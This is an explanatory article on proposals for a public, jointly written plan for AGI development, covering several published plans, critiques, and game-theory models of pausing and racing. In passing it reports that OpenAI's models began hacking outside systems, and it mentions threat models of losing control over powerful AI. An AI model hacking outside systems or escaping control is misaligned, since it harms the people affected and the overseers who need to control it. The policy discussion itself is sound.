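# A public, jointly written plan for the development of artificial general intelligence

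## What a public, jointly written AGI plan is and who has proposed one

A public, jointly written AGI plan is a document that sets out what companies, governments and other groups should do as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Anyone can read it, and people from several organisations or camps can change its text. AGI means an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Several researchers and writers have called for such a plan or something close to it, and a few have begun to draft one.

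Any such plan has to deal with the developers, meaning the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are improving quickly. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *What's the short timeline plan?* that AI systems would reliably do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026, up from tasks of about half an hour in 2024. He also pointed out that models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks researchers use to measure them.

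Developers also compete, and the competition becomes a race when each gives up some safety for speed because it fears that others will arrive first. Suppose two companies would each like six more months of testing before they launch a model, and each would wait if it could count on the other to wait. Neither can, so both launch early without the extra testing. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains that its author once opposed openness about AGI development for fear of setting off a race, but now thinks the rivals will go about as fast as they can anyway.

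People who want a plan tend to think the stakes are very high. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the present course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. They list four sources of risk: developers may fail to control powerful AI, rogue actors may misuse it, great powers may go to war, and an authoritarian regime may entrench itself. Even if their estimate is too high, no single company could deal with all four risks, because its strategy might cover the control of its own models but could not settle relations between great powers.

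A plan differs from a forecast, which only describes what will happen. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has written both. Its scenario *AI 2027* set out what the group expected, while its *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is in the group's words "a recommendation, not a prediction". Publishing a plan also differs from publishing AI research or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A public plan can still call for a good deal of secrecy. Hobbhahn, for example, wants developers to publish detailed plans and also to guard their weights far more tightly.

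### Public and jointly written

A plan can be public or joint without being both. OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" is public, but the company controls the text. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* reproduces passages from a draft by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a critic's remarks after each. These outside comments are sometimes detailed, but they fall short of joint writing because the critic could only suggest changes.

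Joint work behind closed doors is common in diplomacy. A close example from AI policy is a session at the seventh Athens Roundtable on "red lines", limits that no AI system or user should cross. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), the session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, universities, civil society, frontier AI companies, national AI safety institutes and international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. The example is imperfect because the participants were looking for limits and opportunities to coordinate, not writing a full plan, and because a public report followed.

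| | One organisation controls the text | Several organisations or camps can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | A company's secret strategy for AGI | A draft that governments negotiate in private; on a smaller scale, the red-lines session that The Future Society describes |
| **Public** | A company's published plan, such as OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" | An open shared plan that anyone can read and outsiders can help to write |

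Publishing a plan lets outsiders find mistakes and hold the writers to their word. Writing it jointly brings in knowledge and objections that one organisation would miss, and may make the participants more willing to follow it. Someone who asks for "a plan" may want it to be public, jointly written, or both, and the proposals below differ on this.

### The plan experiment

One proposal that asks for both is a short entry on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Its author presents "the plan" as an experiment in collaborative discussion, meant to help humans navigate the development of AGI. The entry probably dates from the 2010s, judging by the vocabulary of a companion page. Both pages may have come from Arbital, an older wiki. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the team behind LessWrong, the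 Alignment Forum's sister site, moved Arbital's public content there with MIRI's help.

The author argues that building AGI is a hard technical problem, and that making sure it benefits all humans makes the problem harder. People in the field also feel a "perceived aura of pressure" from several directions at once. By calling the pressure "perceived", the author places the trouble partly in people's heads, and proposes to deal with it there by recognising how the pressure shows itself in each individual. The author then argues that a full remedy requires the plan to be public.

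The author looked to American emergency planning as a model for the finished document. The National Response Framework describes how the federal government organises its response to natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other catastrophes. Its intended readers include families, businesses, charities, faith groups and local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies, so that each can find its part in the response. The author imagined a similar but more proactive document for AGI, since a response framework mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. The author thought a second model, the National Incident Management System, might be a closer fit. It gives agencies at every level of government, private companies and nonprofits a common approach to working together on incidents of any cause or size.

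Both models depend on a central authority. The federal government can tell its agencies to adopt a framework and can use money and legal powers to encourage everyone else to do so. No authority has comparable power over AGI developers in different countries. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding the form of the document (who does what, in language each party can use) than for explaining why anyone would obey it.

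Most of the content would come from one-on-one conversations. The interviewer would follow guidelines meant to keep their own opinions out of the way, because it is hard to understand another person's view while defending your own. If this worked well, the author would gladly go further and create a new class of participants in the field of existential risk (the study of threats to humanity's survival) who, like mediators, would have a role that forbids them to interfere in AI development at all. Employees of rival AI developers might presumably talk more freely to someone with no project to advance.

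The author also wanted very few interviewers, ideally one. A single interviewer who remembers every earlier conversation can draw on all of them in the next, while two who split the work can each draw on only half. With 40 conversations, for example, one interviewer can compare 780 different pairs. Two interviewers with 20 conversations each can compare only 380 pairs between them, unless they brief each other. The author conceded that a single interviewer was probably unrealistic and settled for keeping the group small.

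The plan would be jointly written in the sense that many people would contribute their views and a handful would write the text. A contributor could change the text only by persuading an interviewer, and would then depend on the interviewer to represent them fairly. Publishing the plan provides some check on this, since contributors can read it and object.

The author proposed two measures of success. The initial measure is how many people's opinions the plan integrates and how happy those people are with the way it represents them. The final measure is whether people refer to the plan and follow it. The author added that perhaps only the initial measure should count. In that case, a plan that represented hundreds of people to their satisfaction would be a success even if it had no effect on any developer. The two parts of the initial measure can also conflict, because a bland text may please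 more people than a specific one.

A companion page, "The Plan", works backwards from a successful launch. In its scenario, a researcher named Jill is about to run a new version of her team's AGI. Her team understands how intelligence works and has solved "value-loading", the problem of giving a machine the right goals. Unlike every earlier version, this one will "go FOOM", meaning it will improve itself very rapidly to far beyond human ability. The team believes it will carry out something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. There is no arms race, or at least Jill strongly believes her team is many months ahead and could take extra time if needed.

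The author then asks what could still go wrong, and thinks the most likely failure is that the team is mistaken about the new version's goals, even though the earlier versions behaved correctly. This is a useful way to begin a plan because each condition in the scene becomes something that earlier steps have to bring about. The condition about the arms race is demanding, since it assumes that somebody has already relieved the outside pressure or that one team is far enough ahead to escape it.

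The author flagged other weak points, including objections to the goal itself. One was that the first AGI to improve itself in this way might use a variation on existing machine-learning methods, which would make the scenario and its list of failures look quite different. Hobbhahn later planned for nearly that case, assuming that AGI would come from the kind of trained model developers already use, with no great advance in understanding. He also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

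### Later calls for a plan

In 2022 MIRI's Rob Bensinger published *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, setting out a point that his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted to spread. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment research, although they disagreed with the approach, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Each company was to settle on a plan, with branches where it was uncertain, and publish it with the sensitive parts left vague. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans, or pieces of plans, that their organisations had not agreed on. Bensinger had not shown the companies a draft and said that the impression might be wrong. He did not ask the companies to write a plan together, and he liked the idea of them competing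 to have the most sensible plan.

In January 2025, Hobbhahn complained that detailed public plans were still missing. He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at a leading developer, and he asked AI developers to publish their plans, without secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. Some developers had already published responsible scaling policies, which tie safety measures to their models' abilities, but he considered these a good step that was not detailed enough. He also invited other people to write plans, and suggested that a funder offer a prize for the best one, judged by an expert panel. He described his own list of measures as a minimum and hoped that the developers already had something much better.

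Apparently in 2025, a newcomer to AI safety with a background in entrepreneurship and strategy posted an appeal to the whole field on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The writer had asked about thirty people at a conference what the overall plan was and found no consensus. The writer called for one comprehensive, high-level plan in a prominent place, not twenty clicks deep on an organisation's website. The community would revise the plan whenever it broadly agreed on something better, and critics would ideally offer a replacement along with their objections. The writer included a rough sketch as an illustration, not as the plan itself. One commenter pointed to existing work, including the agenda by Barnett and Scher, as among the most detailed on governance.

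In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* after about a year's work. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, a discussion thread on the EA Forum, lists six named authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their recommendations are mainly about what governments should do. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan at its most basic as an arms control deal between the two countries. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* presented it with the complaint that nobody else had a plan for AI "if this AI thing turns out to be real". *Plan A* is public, and one team wrote it. The AI Futures Project said it would next respond to comments and critiques, which lets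 outsiders argue with the text but gives them no power to change it.

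## Deciding whether to publish one shared plan

People who want AGI plans published disagree about how many there should be. In 2022 MIRI asked each developer for its own plan, while the newcomer who appealed to the field on the EA Forum wanted one plan that everybody would rally behind. Some arguments for publishing support both requests, but others support only one.

### What authors gain from writing a plan down

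An AGI project should write a plan because doing so forces it to state its crucial assumptions concretely, in one place. Rob Bensinger, who wrote up MIRI's challenge, valued plans for this reason, though he did not expect events to follow anyone's plan. Different people hold the many assumptions a project depends on, and a contradiction between two of them can go unnoticed for a long time when they are in separate heads and documents. Someone who has to fit them into one text will notice the conflict, and will find it easier to see which decisions must change when an assumption turns out to be false.

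Suppose a company's safety team expects to spend six months testing the first model that can do AI research unaided, while its finance team has promised investors that the same model will be on sale within weeks. Each team's document makes sense by itself, but the company couldn't combine them into one timeline without changing at least one.

These premises are plausible, but they only support writing a plan, not publishing it. A company that kept its plan secret would notice the same contradictions. Publishing the plan also proves that it exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky could only guess in 2022 that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan. A commenter under Bensinger's post, who also could not check, expected plenty of strategic thinking at both companies but perhaps no agreed document.

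Publishing can also expose contradictions between organisations. Suppose two developers each plan to slow down once they are safely ahead of the other. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but at least one must fail. Readers can see this by comparing separately published plans, though the developers may need a joint plan to fix it.

### Outside readers and rival plans

Insiders miss some of their own mistakes because they share the assumptions that led to them. Outsiders with other training can catch these mistakes if they can read the plan while there is still time to change it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt the case for planning around superintelligence, give a medical example. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds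 of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors were already treating.

Hospitals exposed that error by using the tool. Nobody can try out an AGI plan in full before AGI arrives, so readers have to find many of its errors by argument, which is less reliable. Having many readers helps. If each of twenty readers independently has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one will spot it is about 88%. That chance falls towards 10% if they all follow the same famous critic. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to have had something like this in mind in 2022 when they asked readers, through Bensinger, to write up their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any, partly to test how superfluous MIRI was.

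Publishing also affects what authors are willing to write, and a public text may become vague. In the comments under his post, Bensinger argued that heavily polished, privately reviewed writing tends to hide people's real reasons behind more respectable ones, and to reflect a group's beliefs more than any individual's. He was defending rough forum posts, but the point applies more strongly to a plan that several organisations have to sign. He recommended arguing in public and accepting some mistakes. Another commenter answered that first impressions and vague hunches have drawbacks too, particularly on important questions where the author has time to do better.

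Companies also have commercial reasons to be vague. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post from October 2023, includes a sample statement for them to adopt. In it, the company would admit that AGI could cause human extinction and explain why it is building AGI anyway, such as concern about a less careful rival or competition from China. It would also name verifiable observations that would make it strongly consider stopping.

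One commenter imagined OpenAI announcing a 10% chance that its AGI would kill more than a billion people while Meta kept calling such talk fearmongering. The commenter thought OpenAI would lose a lot of business and might attract regulators first. Another replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance of his technology ending civilisation at around 25%, apparently without significant losses to his company. This is only one anecdote, and customers may take an official document more seriously than an interview. Companies might be safer publishing together, so that none is put at a disadvantage by going first, although the commenter who suggested this saw a possible antitrust problem.

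Bensinger had a different worry about ideas that are good but strange. A public document may not have room to justify a long chain of reasoning, and readers who first see a weak version of an idea may dismiss a strong one later. He was willing to let authors keep such steps abstract, as long as the plan stayed much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and be conscientious about safety afterwards. This seems fine for a step or two, but if the whole plan depends on an idea its authors expect the public to reject, leaving that idea out prevents outsiders from checking the part that most needs checking.

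Bensinger hoped for a competition to produce the sanest plan. Such a competition will improve plans only if readers can tell a sane plan from one that merely sounds sane, and if developers care what those readers think. Developers must also act on what they publish, and this condition is the most likely to fail, because a company can easily copy a rival's best paragraph without following it. The model statement from 2023 would help a little, because outsiders could check whether the named observations had occurred and how the company had reacted. Competition needs at least two plans, so this is an argument for publishing plans and against merging them into one.

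Experts have favoured publication by individual developers for some time. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported a survey they ran at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 (55.4%) replied. About half of the respondents worked at AGI companies, and most of the others worked in universities or civil society.

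Of the 39 people who responded to an optional statement, 35 (89.7%) agreed somewhat or strongly that AGI companies should make public how they intend to keep their systems safe and aligned, and none disagreed. Of 51 people, 44 (86.3%) agreed that labs should state publicly how they see the risks and benefits of AGI, including how much risk they are willing to take, and one disagreed.

These figures are less striking than they look. Items in the survey won 85.2% agreement on average, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the items' abstract wording contributed to this. A respondent could endorse publishing a strategy without deciding how detailed it should be or when it should be published. The sample also leaned strongly towards people who already worked on AGI safety and governance.

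The survey had no item about a shared plan. The closest items, on cooperation between rival companies, received much less support. Only 59% of respondents agreed that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment, and 42% that labs should notify one another before deploying them. Participants at a workshop during the survey period listed antitrust law and the fear that plaintiffs would use disclosed risks against companies in court among the obstacles to spreading good practices. One respondent did suggest, unprompted, that labs should have written plans for what they would do with an AGI.

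### One plan for the whole field

The newcomer on the EA Forum asked readers to imagine a carpenter who hears that a community centre is being built and spends months making a beautiful door for it, then arrives at the site to find an open-air pavilion with no walls. The carpenter's friends in the same workshop could have coordinated perfectly on the hinges and panels and still not known that the building didn't need a door.

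The argument behind the story is that AI will be safe only if several pieces are in place together. People who choose their projects separately will produce too much of some pieces and leave others out. One prominent plan would show everybody what is missing, so the field should have one.

To look for missing pieces, the newcomer imagined that several lines of work had each succeeded completely and asked whether AI would then be safe. In three cases, the solution would still have to be adopted and enforced everywhere. If Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found a way to control even a hostile superintelligence, somebody would still have to make every developer use it. If the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley invented a training method that gives AI the right goals, OpenAI might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining its models, and Google might need years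 of new research. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, other states and smaller groups could still go ahead.

Although the exercise was rough, its result supports the claim that a plan exposes gaps. But the result depends on the newcomer's assumption that many people will eventually be able to build powerful AI. If only a handful of companies ever could, enforcement would be a much smaller problem. A good map of who is working on what would also reveal duplicated work, without anyone having to agree on a plan. And some duplication is useful, since two teams that test the same safety method can check each other's work.

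The newcomer accepted that one shared plan could be a single point of failure. If it starts from a wrong idea of how AI will develop, it may mislead the whole field and deprive an unusual idea that would have worked of support. Some people would therefore prefer many different approaches and no shared plan.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the approaches are alternatives or are all needed together. Suppose any of five approaches could make AI safe by itself, and each has an independent 20% chance of working. Pursuing all five gives a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. Moving everyone to a single approach would have to more than triple its chance of success to do as well. Now suppose instead that safety requires a method of controlling AI systems, a way to verify that developers use it, and governments willing to enforce its use. However many teams work on control,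 they won't make AI safe if nobody works on enforcement. It therefore makes sense to spread effort across rival methods of control, while a shared plan makes more sense for combining control with verification and enforcement.

The newcomer replied that a plan can itself spread effort across different approaches. For instance, it could have everyone pursue their own ideas for two years and then concentrate on whatever had done best, or it could reserve a share of people and money for alternatives. This answers the objection that a plan is too rigid fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the worry about crowding out alternatives, because funders and new researchers will probably look at the main plan first, whatever share it reserves for other work. The newcomer admitted that moving people between approaches also takes money and retraining.

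Another worry is that critics will discredit the plan without offering a replacement. The newcomer wanted critics to propose a better alternative where they could, and would keep a flawed plan as the best available until someone did. But a flawed plan can be worse than none. A critic might show that a proposed treaty could not detect hidden data centres, so countries that complied would slow down while one that cheated pulled ahead. People should then stop following that part of the plan, even if the critic has no better treaty. The newcomer would let such critics add the flaw to a list of open problems, but the bad step would stay in force.

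Agreement on one plan may also be hard to get because people disagree about whether to pause AI development. When the newcomer looked for existing plans, *A Narrow Path* was the closest match, and it begins with a pause. The newcomer would have been happy to make it the field's first shared plan, but someone who thinks a pause is a mistake could hardly sign it and would do better to publish a rival plan.

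### The people whose lives are at stake

The arguments so far depend on publication improving plans or the work that follows from them, but another argument applies even if it improves neither. Developers who build AGI while admitting that it might kill everyone impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. People have a right to know about a serious risk that others impose on them, and to contest it. They cannot contest a plan they cannot read, so developers should publish their plans.

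A commenter under *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* similarly accepted that a goal might be worth risking the Earth for in some extreme cases, but called it indefensible to take that risk unilaterally and without being open about it. Another commenter would have been satisfied if any developers who think the risk is tiny had published that opinion, because the disagreement would then be public.

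The right applies to whatever plan guides a developer's decisions, so a brochure would not satisfy it. Developers could still withhold details that would help an attacker. The right does not favour one plan over several, since people need to see every plan that puts them at risk. It does give some support to joint writing. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues suggested holding citizens' assemblies and having the public help decide how much risk is acceptable, both of which go further than letting people read a finished plan.

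Planners also owe reasons to the people they would restrict. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A plan that required a licence to build certain models would bind many people who do not share the planners' fear of superintelligence. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone could apply this standard consistently, and asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet it. The standard may be too strict to rule out a policy on its own, but it still gives planners a good reason to show their evidence before asking for restrictions.

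### The case against planning for superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to take decades to have its full effect. A new capability changes little until companies turn it into products, people adopt them and organisations rearrange their work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

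The two authors consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and see no use in picturing a world beyond the advanced but manageable AI they describe. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and said that detailed scenarios for some future year make sense only to people who already hold the rival view. They also expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving quickly, so they do not count a new breakthrough as evidence against their view.

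They have other reasons besides this forecast to oppose a common plan. They think experts will probably never agree about the risks, because the two camps differ in worldview as well as in evidence. They also don't think probabilities can settle the matter. Nobody has anything for an AI catastrophe comparable to an insurer's count of past car accidents or a poker player's exact model of the game, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

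In their view, compromise fails as well, because some of the measures conflict. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many applications exposed to the same weakness. Computer worms in the 2000s exploited the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows in a similar way. Releasing models openly gives defenders better tools, but could let loose a superintelligence that nobody controls.

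The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, recommends resilience, a society's ability to keep working when harmed. It gives examples of what governments could do, such as paying experts to look for software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. They could also improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. Restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint, which a cheaper way to train models could suddenly remove.

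The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people should prepare early even if the crisis is 25 or 100 years away. It pointed to the American federal debt and to bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics, problems that earlier generations could have eased with less effort. These examples show that delay makes a problem harder to solve when people can see it coming. They are a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that nobody can see this crisis clearly enough to prepare for it. The project also questioned whether spreading AI widely would make a crisis easier to handle, asking whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

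A person can be unsure about superintelligence and still want some preparation for it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a post on responsible AI scepticism (Williams, 2026), breaks the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the view as the work of charlatans, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously. One of the claims could also be false even if another is true. A careful plan could list the claims each step depends on, so that a reader who accepts only the first claim would know which steps still made sense.

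Resilience needs planning too, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Governments would have to pass laws, find money, build early-warning systems and get many decision-makers to work together, and so far they have done little of this. A document that said who would secure which hospitals, and by when, would fit their programme well, but they object to plans that rely on central control and on a forecast they reject.

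They also leave room for a plan that branches depending on how AI develops. In their original essay, they hoped both camps could agree on measures that help in any future, such as research funding, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. They would pursue more divisive measures, including open model releases, cautiously and be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expected. A plan could adopt this policy directly if it defined what would count as a different course of development.

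Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) comes close to naming a sign that it is time to switch plans. Proponents of the normal-technology view, who wrote it with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, agreed that their view would have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Its arrival would be a very late signal to switch plans, and the group said it was working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier.

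The same statement shows how much of a plan the two camps could write together. It calls for independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and detailed public reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe. It also says that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, likewise aims to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. It starts from the need for an environment in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and for enough stability between competing powers to build that environment.

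Open models are harder to cover in a shared plan, because the same release could help in the future one camp expects and do great damage in the future the other expects. A single plan would have to take a side or be vague, while two rival plans could each be clear. Action has been slow even where the camps agree. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had not yet seen concrete federal action in the United States on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

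## Whether an open plan reduces pressure on decision-makers

Agreement between the two camps does little by itself, because someone in a company or a government still has to act on it while under pressure from rivals, investors and colleagues to do otherwise. The plan experiment's author believed that only a public plan could fully relieve such pressure, but did not explain how publishing one would make a chief executive feel free to wait. Whether publishing helps depends on which pressure the executive is under, and it can make some pressures worse.

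### The pressures on a company head or an official

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and its lead, and the world gains little safety if everyone else continues.

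A public plan could ease this fear with conditional commitments, which are promises to act in a certain way if a stated condition holds. Anthropic made one in June 2026. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, once systems for checking this exist. If its rivals carry on, the condition fails and Anthropic doesn't have to slow down. The promise also gives a rival that wants to pause some reason to expect that Anthropic would do the same. Promising to stop on a fixed date would be riskier, because rivals would know the date in advance and could time a launch for the pause.

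Decision-makers fear that a rival is already ahead partly because they have to guess what it is doing. A chief executive who hears that a competitor has begun its largest training run yet has to allow for the chance that the competitor will skip most of its tests and put the new model straight to work on AI research. The executive has less to fear if the competitor has published which tests it will run before using the model, and outside reviewers report whether it ran them. But the same plan might reveal that the competitor has reached a milestone the executive did not expect for another year, and the executive might then cut tests at their own company.

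Someone who makes a decision in secret has to answer for it alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives who heed such warnings have to explain the delay to people who may never see the disaster it prevented. If a public plan requires a delay after a failed test, the decision no longer depends on one person's judgement, and everyone who helped write the rule shares the blame if the delay proves unnecessary.

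Shared blame can also make people careless. An executive has less reason to check the model again if they can point to a plan with forty signatures after an accident than if they expect the accident to end their career. A sensible plan would spread the blame for waiting but keep the executive personally responsible for going ahead.

In 2026, investors had large sums at stake in how fast AI companies moved. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. A company that publishes its conditions for delaying a model before it sells shares has at least warned the buyers,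 but publishing them doesn't reduce the money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market that depends on the AI story at roughly 40%, so a delay announced jointly by several companies might frighten investors more than a delay by one.

Officials have a similar fear of other countries. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. An official who delays a military project is harder to accuse of weakness when applying a plan that allies and political opponents have already accepted than when acting on personal judgement. But if a defence ministry classifies the project, the people who run it cannot cite a public plan to defend a delay.

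Publishing a plan also invites backlash. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". When Amodei urged a slowdown in September 2026, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported this beneath Donald Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Other executives may therefore decide to slow down quietly or not at all.

A public promise is also embarrassing to change. If a company has announced that it will pause when a model passes a certain test, and researchers then find that the test measures the wrong thing, dropping the rule will look like breaking a promise. The company may keep a bad rule for that reason, or write a vaguer one next time.

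### Two developers and a pause

An example with two developers, A and B, shows how much a plan would have to change. Each decides whether to pause for six months without knowing what the other will do.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing earns A an average of 4p. Continuing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

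When p is 0.5, A expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it continues, even though both developers would most prefer that both pause. If a credible plan raises p to 0.8, A expects 3.2 from pausing and 2.8 from continuing, so it pauses without anyone having to punish it or change what it wants.

B reasons the same way, so A also has to think about what B expects of A. Suppose B privately assures A that it will probably pause. A may believe that B is sincere but still worry that B will change its mind because it has heard nothing in return. A published plan helps because it creates common knowledge, meaning that both developers have read it, both know that the other has read it, and so on. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it helped to establish common knowledge about the possible need for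 coordination.

Political cover and backlash change the payoff for pausing alone. If a plan protects a company that does so, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, A needs only a 1/2 chance that B will pause. If backlash lowers the payoff to −1, A needs at least a 3/4 chance. A plan could thus make each developer more confident that the other will pause and still fail, if it also made pausing alone more humiliating.

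A pause is harder with more than two developers. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. If A has five rivals and one holdout would spoil the pause, A needs a 2/3 chance that all five will pause. If they decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to pause. At 80% each, the chance that all five pause is about a third. A shared plan can help by making their decisions less independent, for example by having everyone respond to the same observable event.

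This assumes that a developer would rather pause with its rivals than continue without them. Suppose continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could take most of the market. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3p on average, which is more than the 4p from pausing for every possible p. Even if A were certain that B would pause, A would do better to continue. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance cannot solve it and someone has to enforce the pause. A penalty of 2 for continuing alone would bring the payoff back down to 3. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be 4.

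Rivals can partly enforce the promise themselves by resuming work as soon as they catch someone cheating. If payoffs build up evenly over the six months, a cheat gains at a rate of 5 until the others notice and 2 afterwards, compared with a steady 4 for keeping the promise. Cheating therefore leaves the cheat better off only if it goes unnoticed for more than four months. Conditional commitments could thus work even in a prisoner's dilemma if verification is fast, but they would fail if a secret lead of a few weeks were enough to decide the race.

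It is unclear which game the developers are playing. What insiders say fits the first set of payoffs better than "the classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios called their situation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one takes in the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who believes this would gain little from continuing alone, since one company can cause the disaster by itself. The second set is much closer to the payoffs of an investor who doubts the danger and expects a trillion-dollar prize, and it may also be closer to those of a government that fears a rival state. A plan could reassure Pachocki without changing what the investor or the government wants.

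### Knowing what rivals can do and knowing what they will do

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model that seems to count against openness. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

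A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, both choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε, and a win is worth s, so it gains εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.

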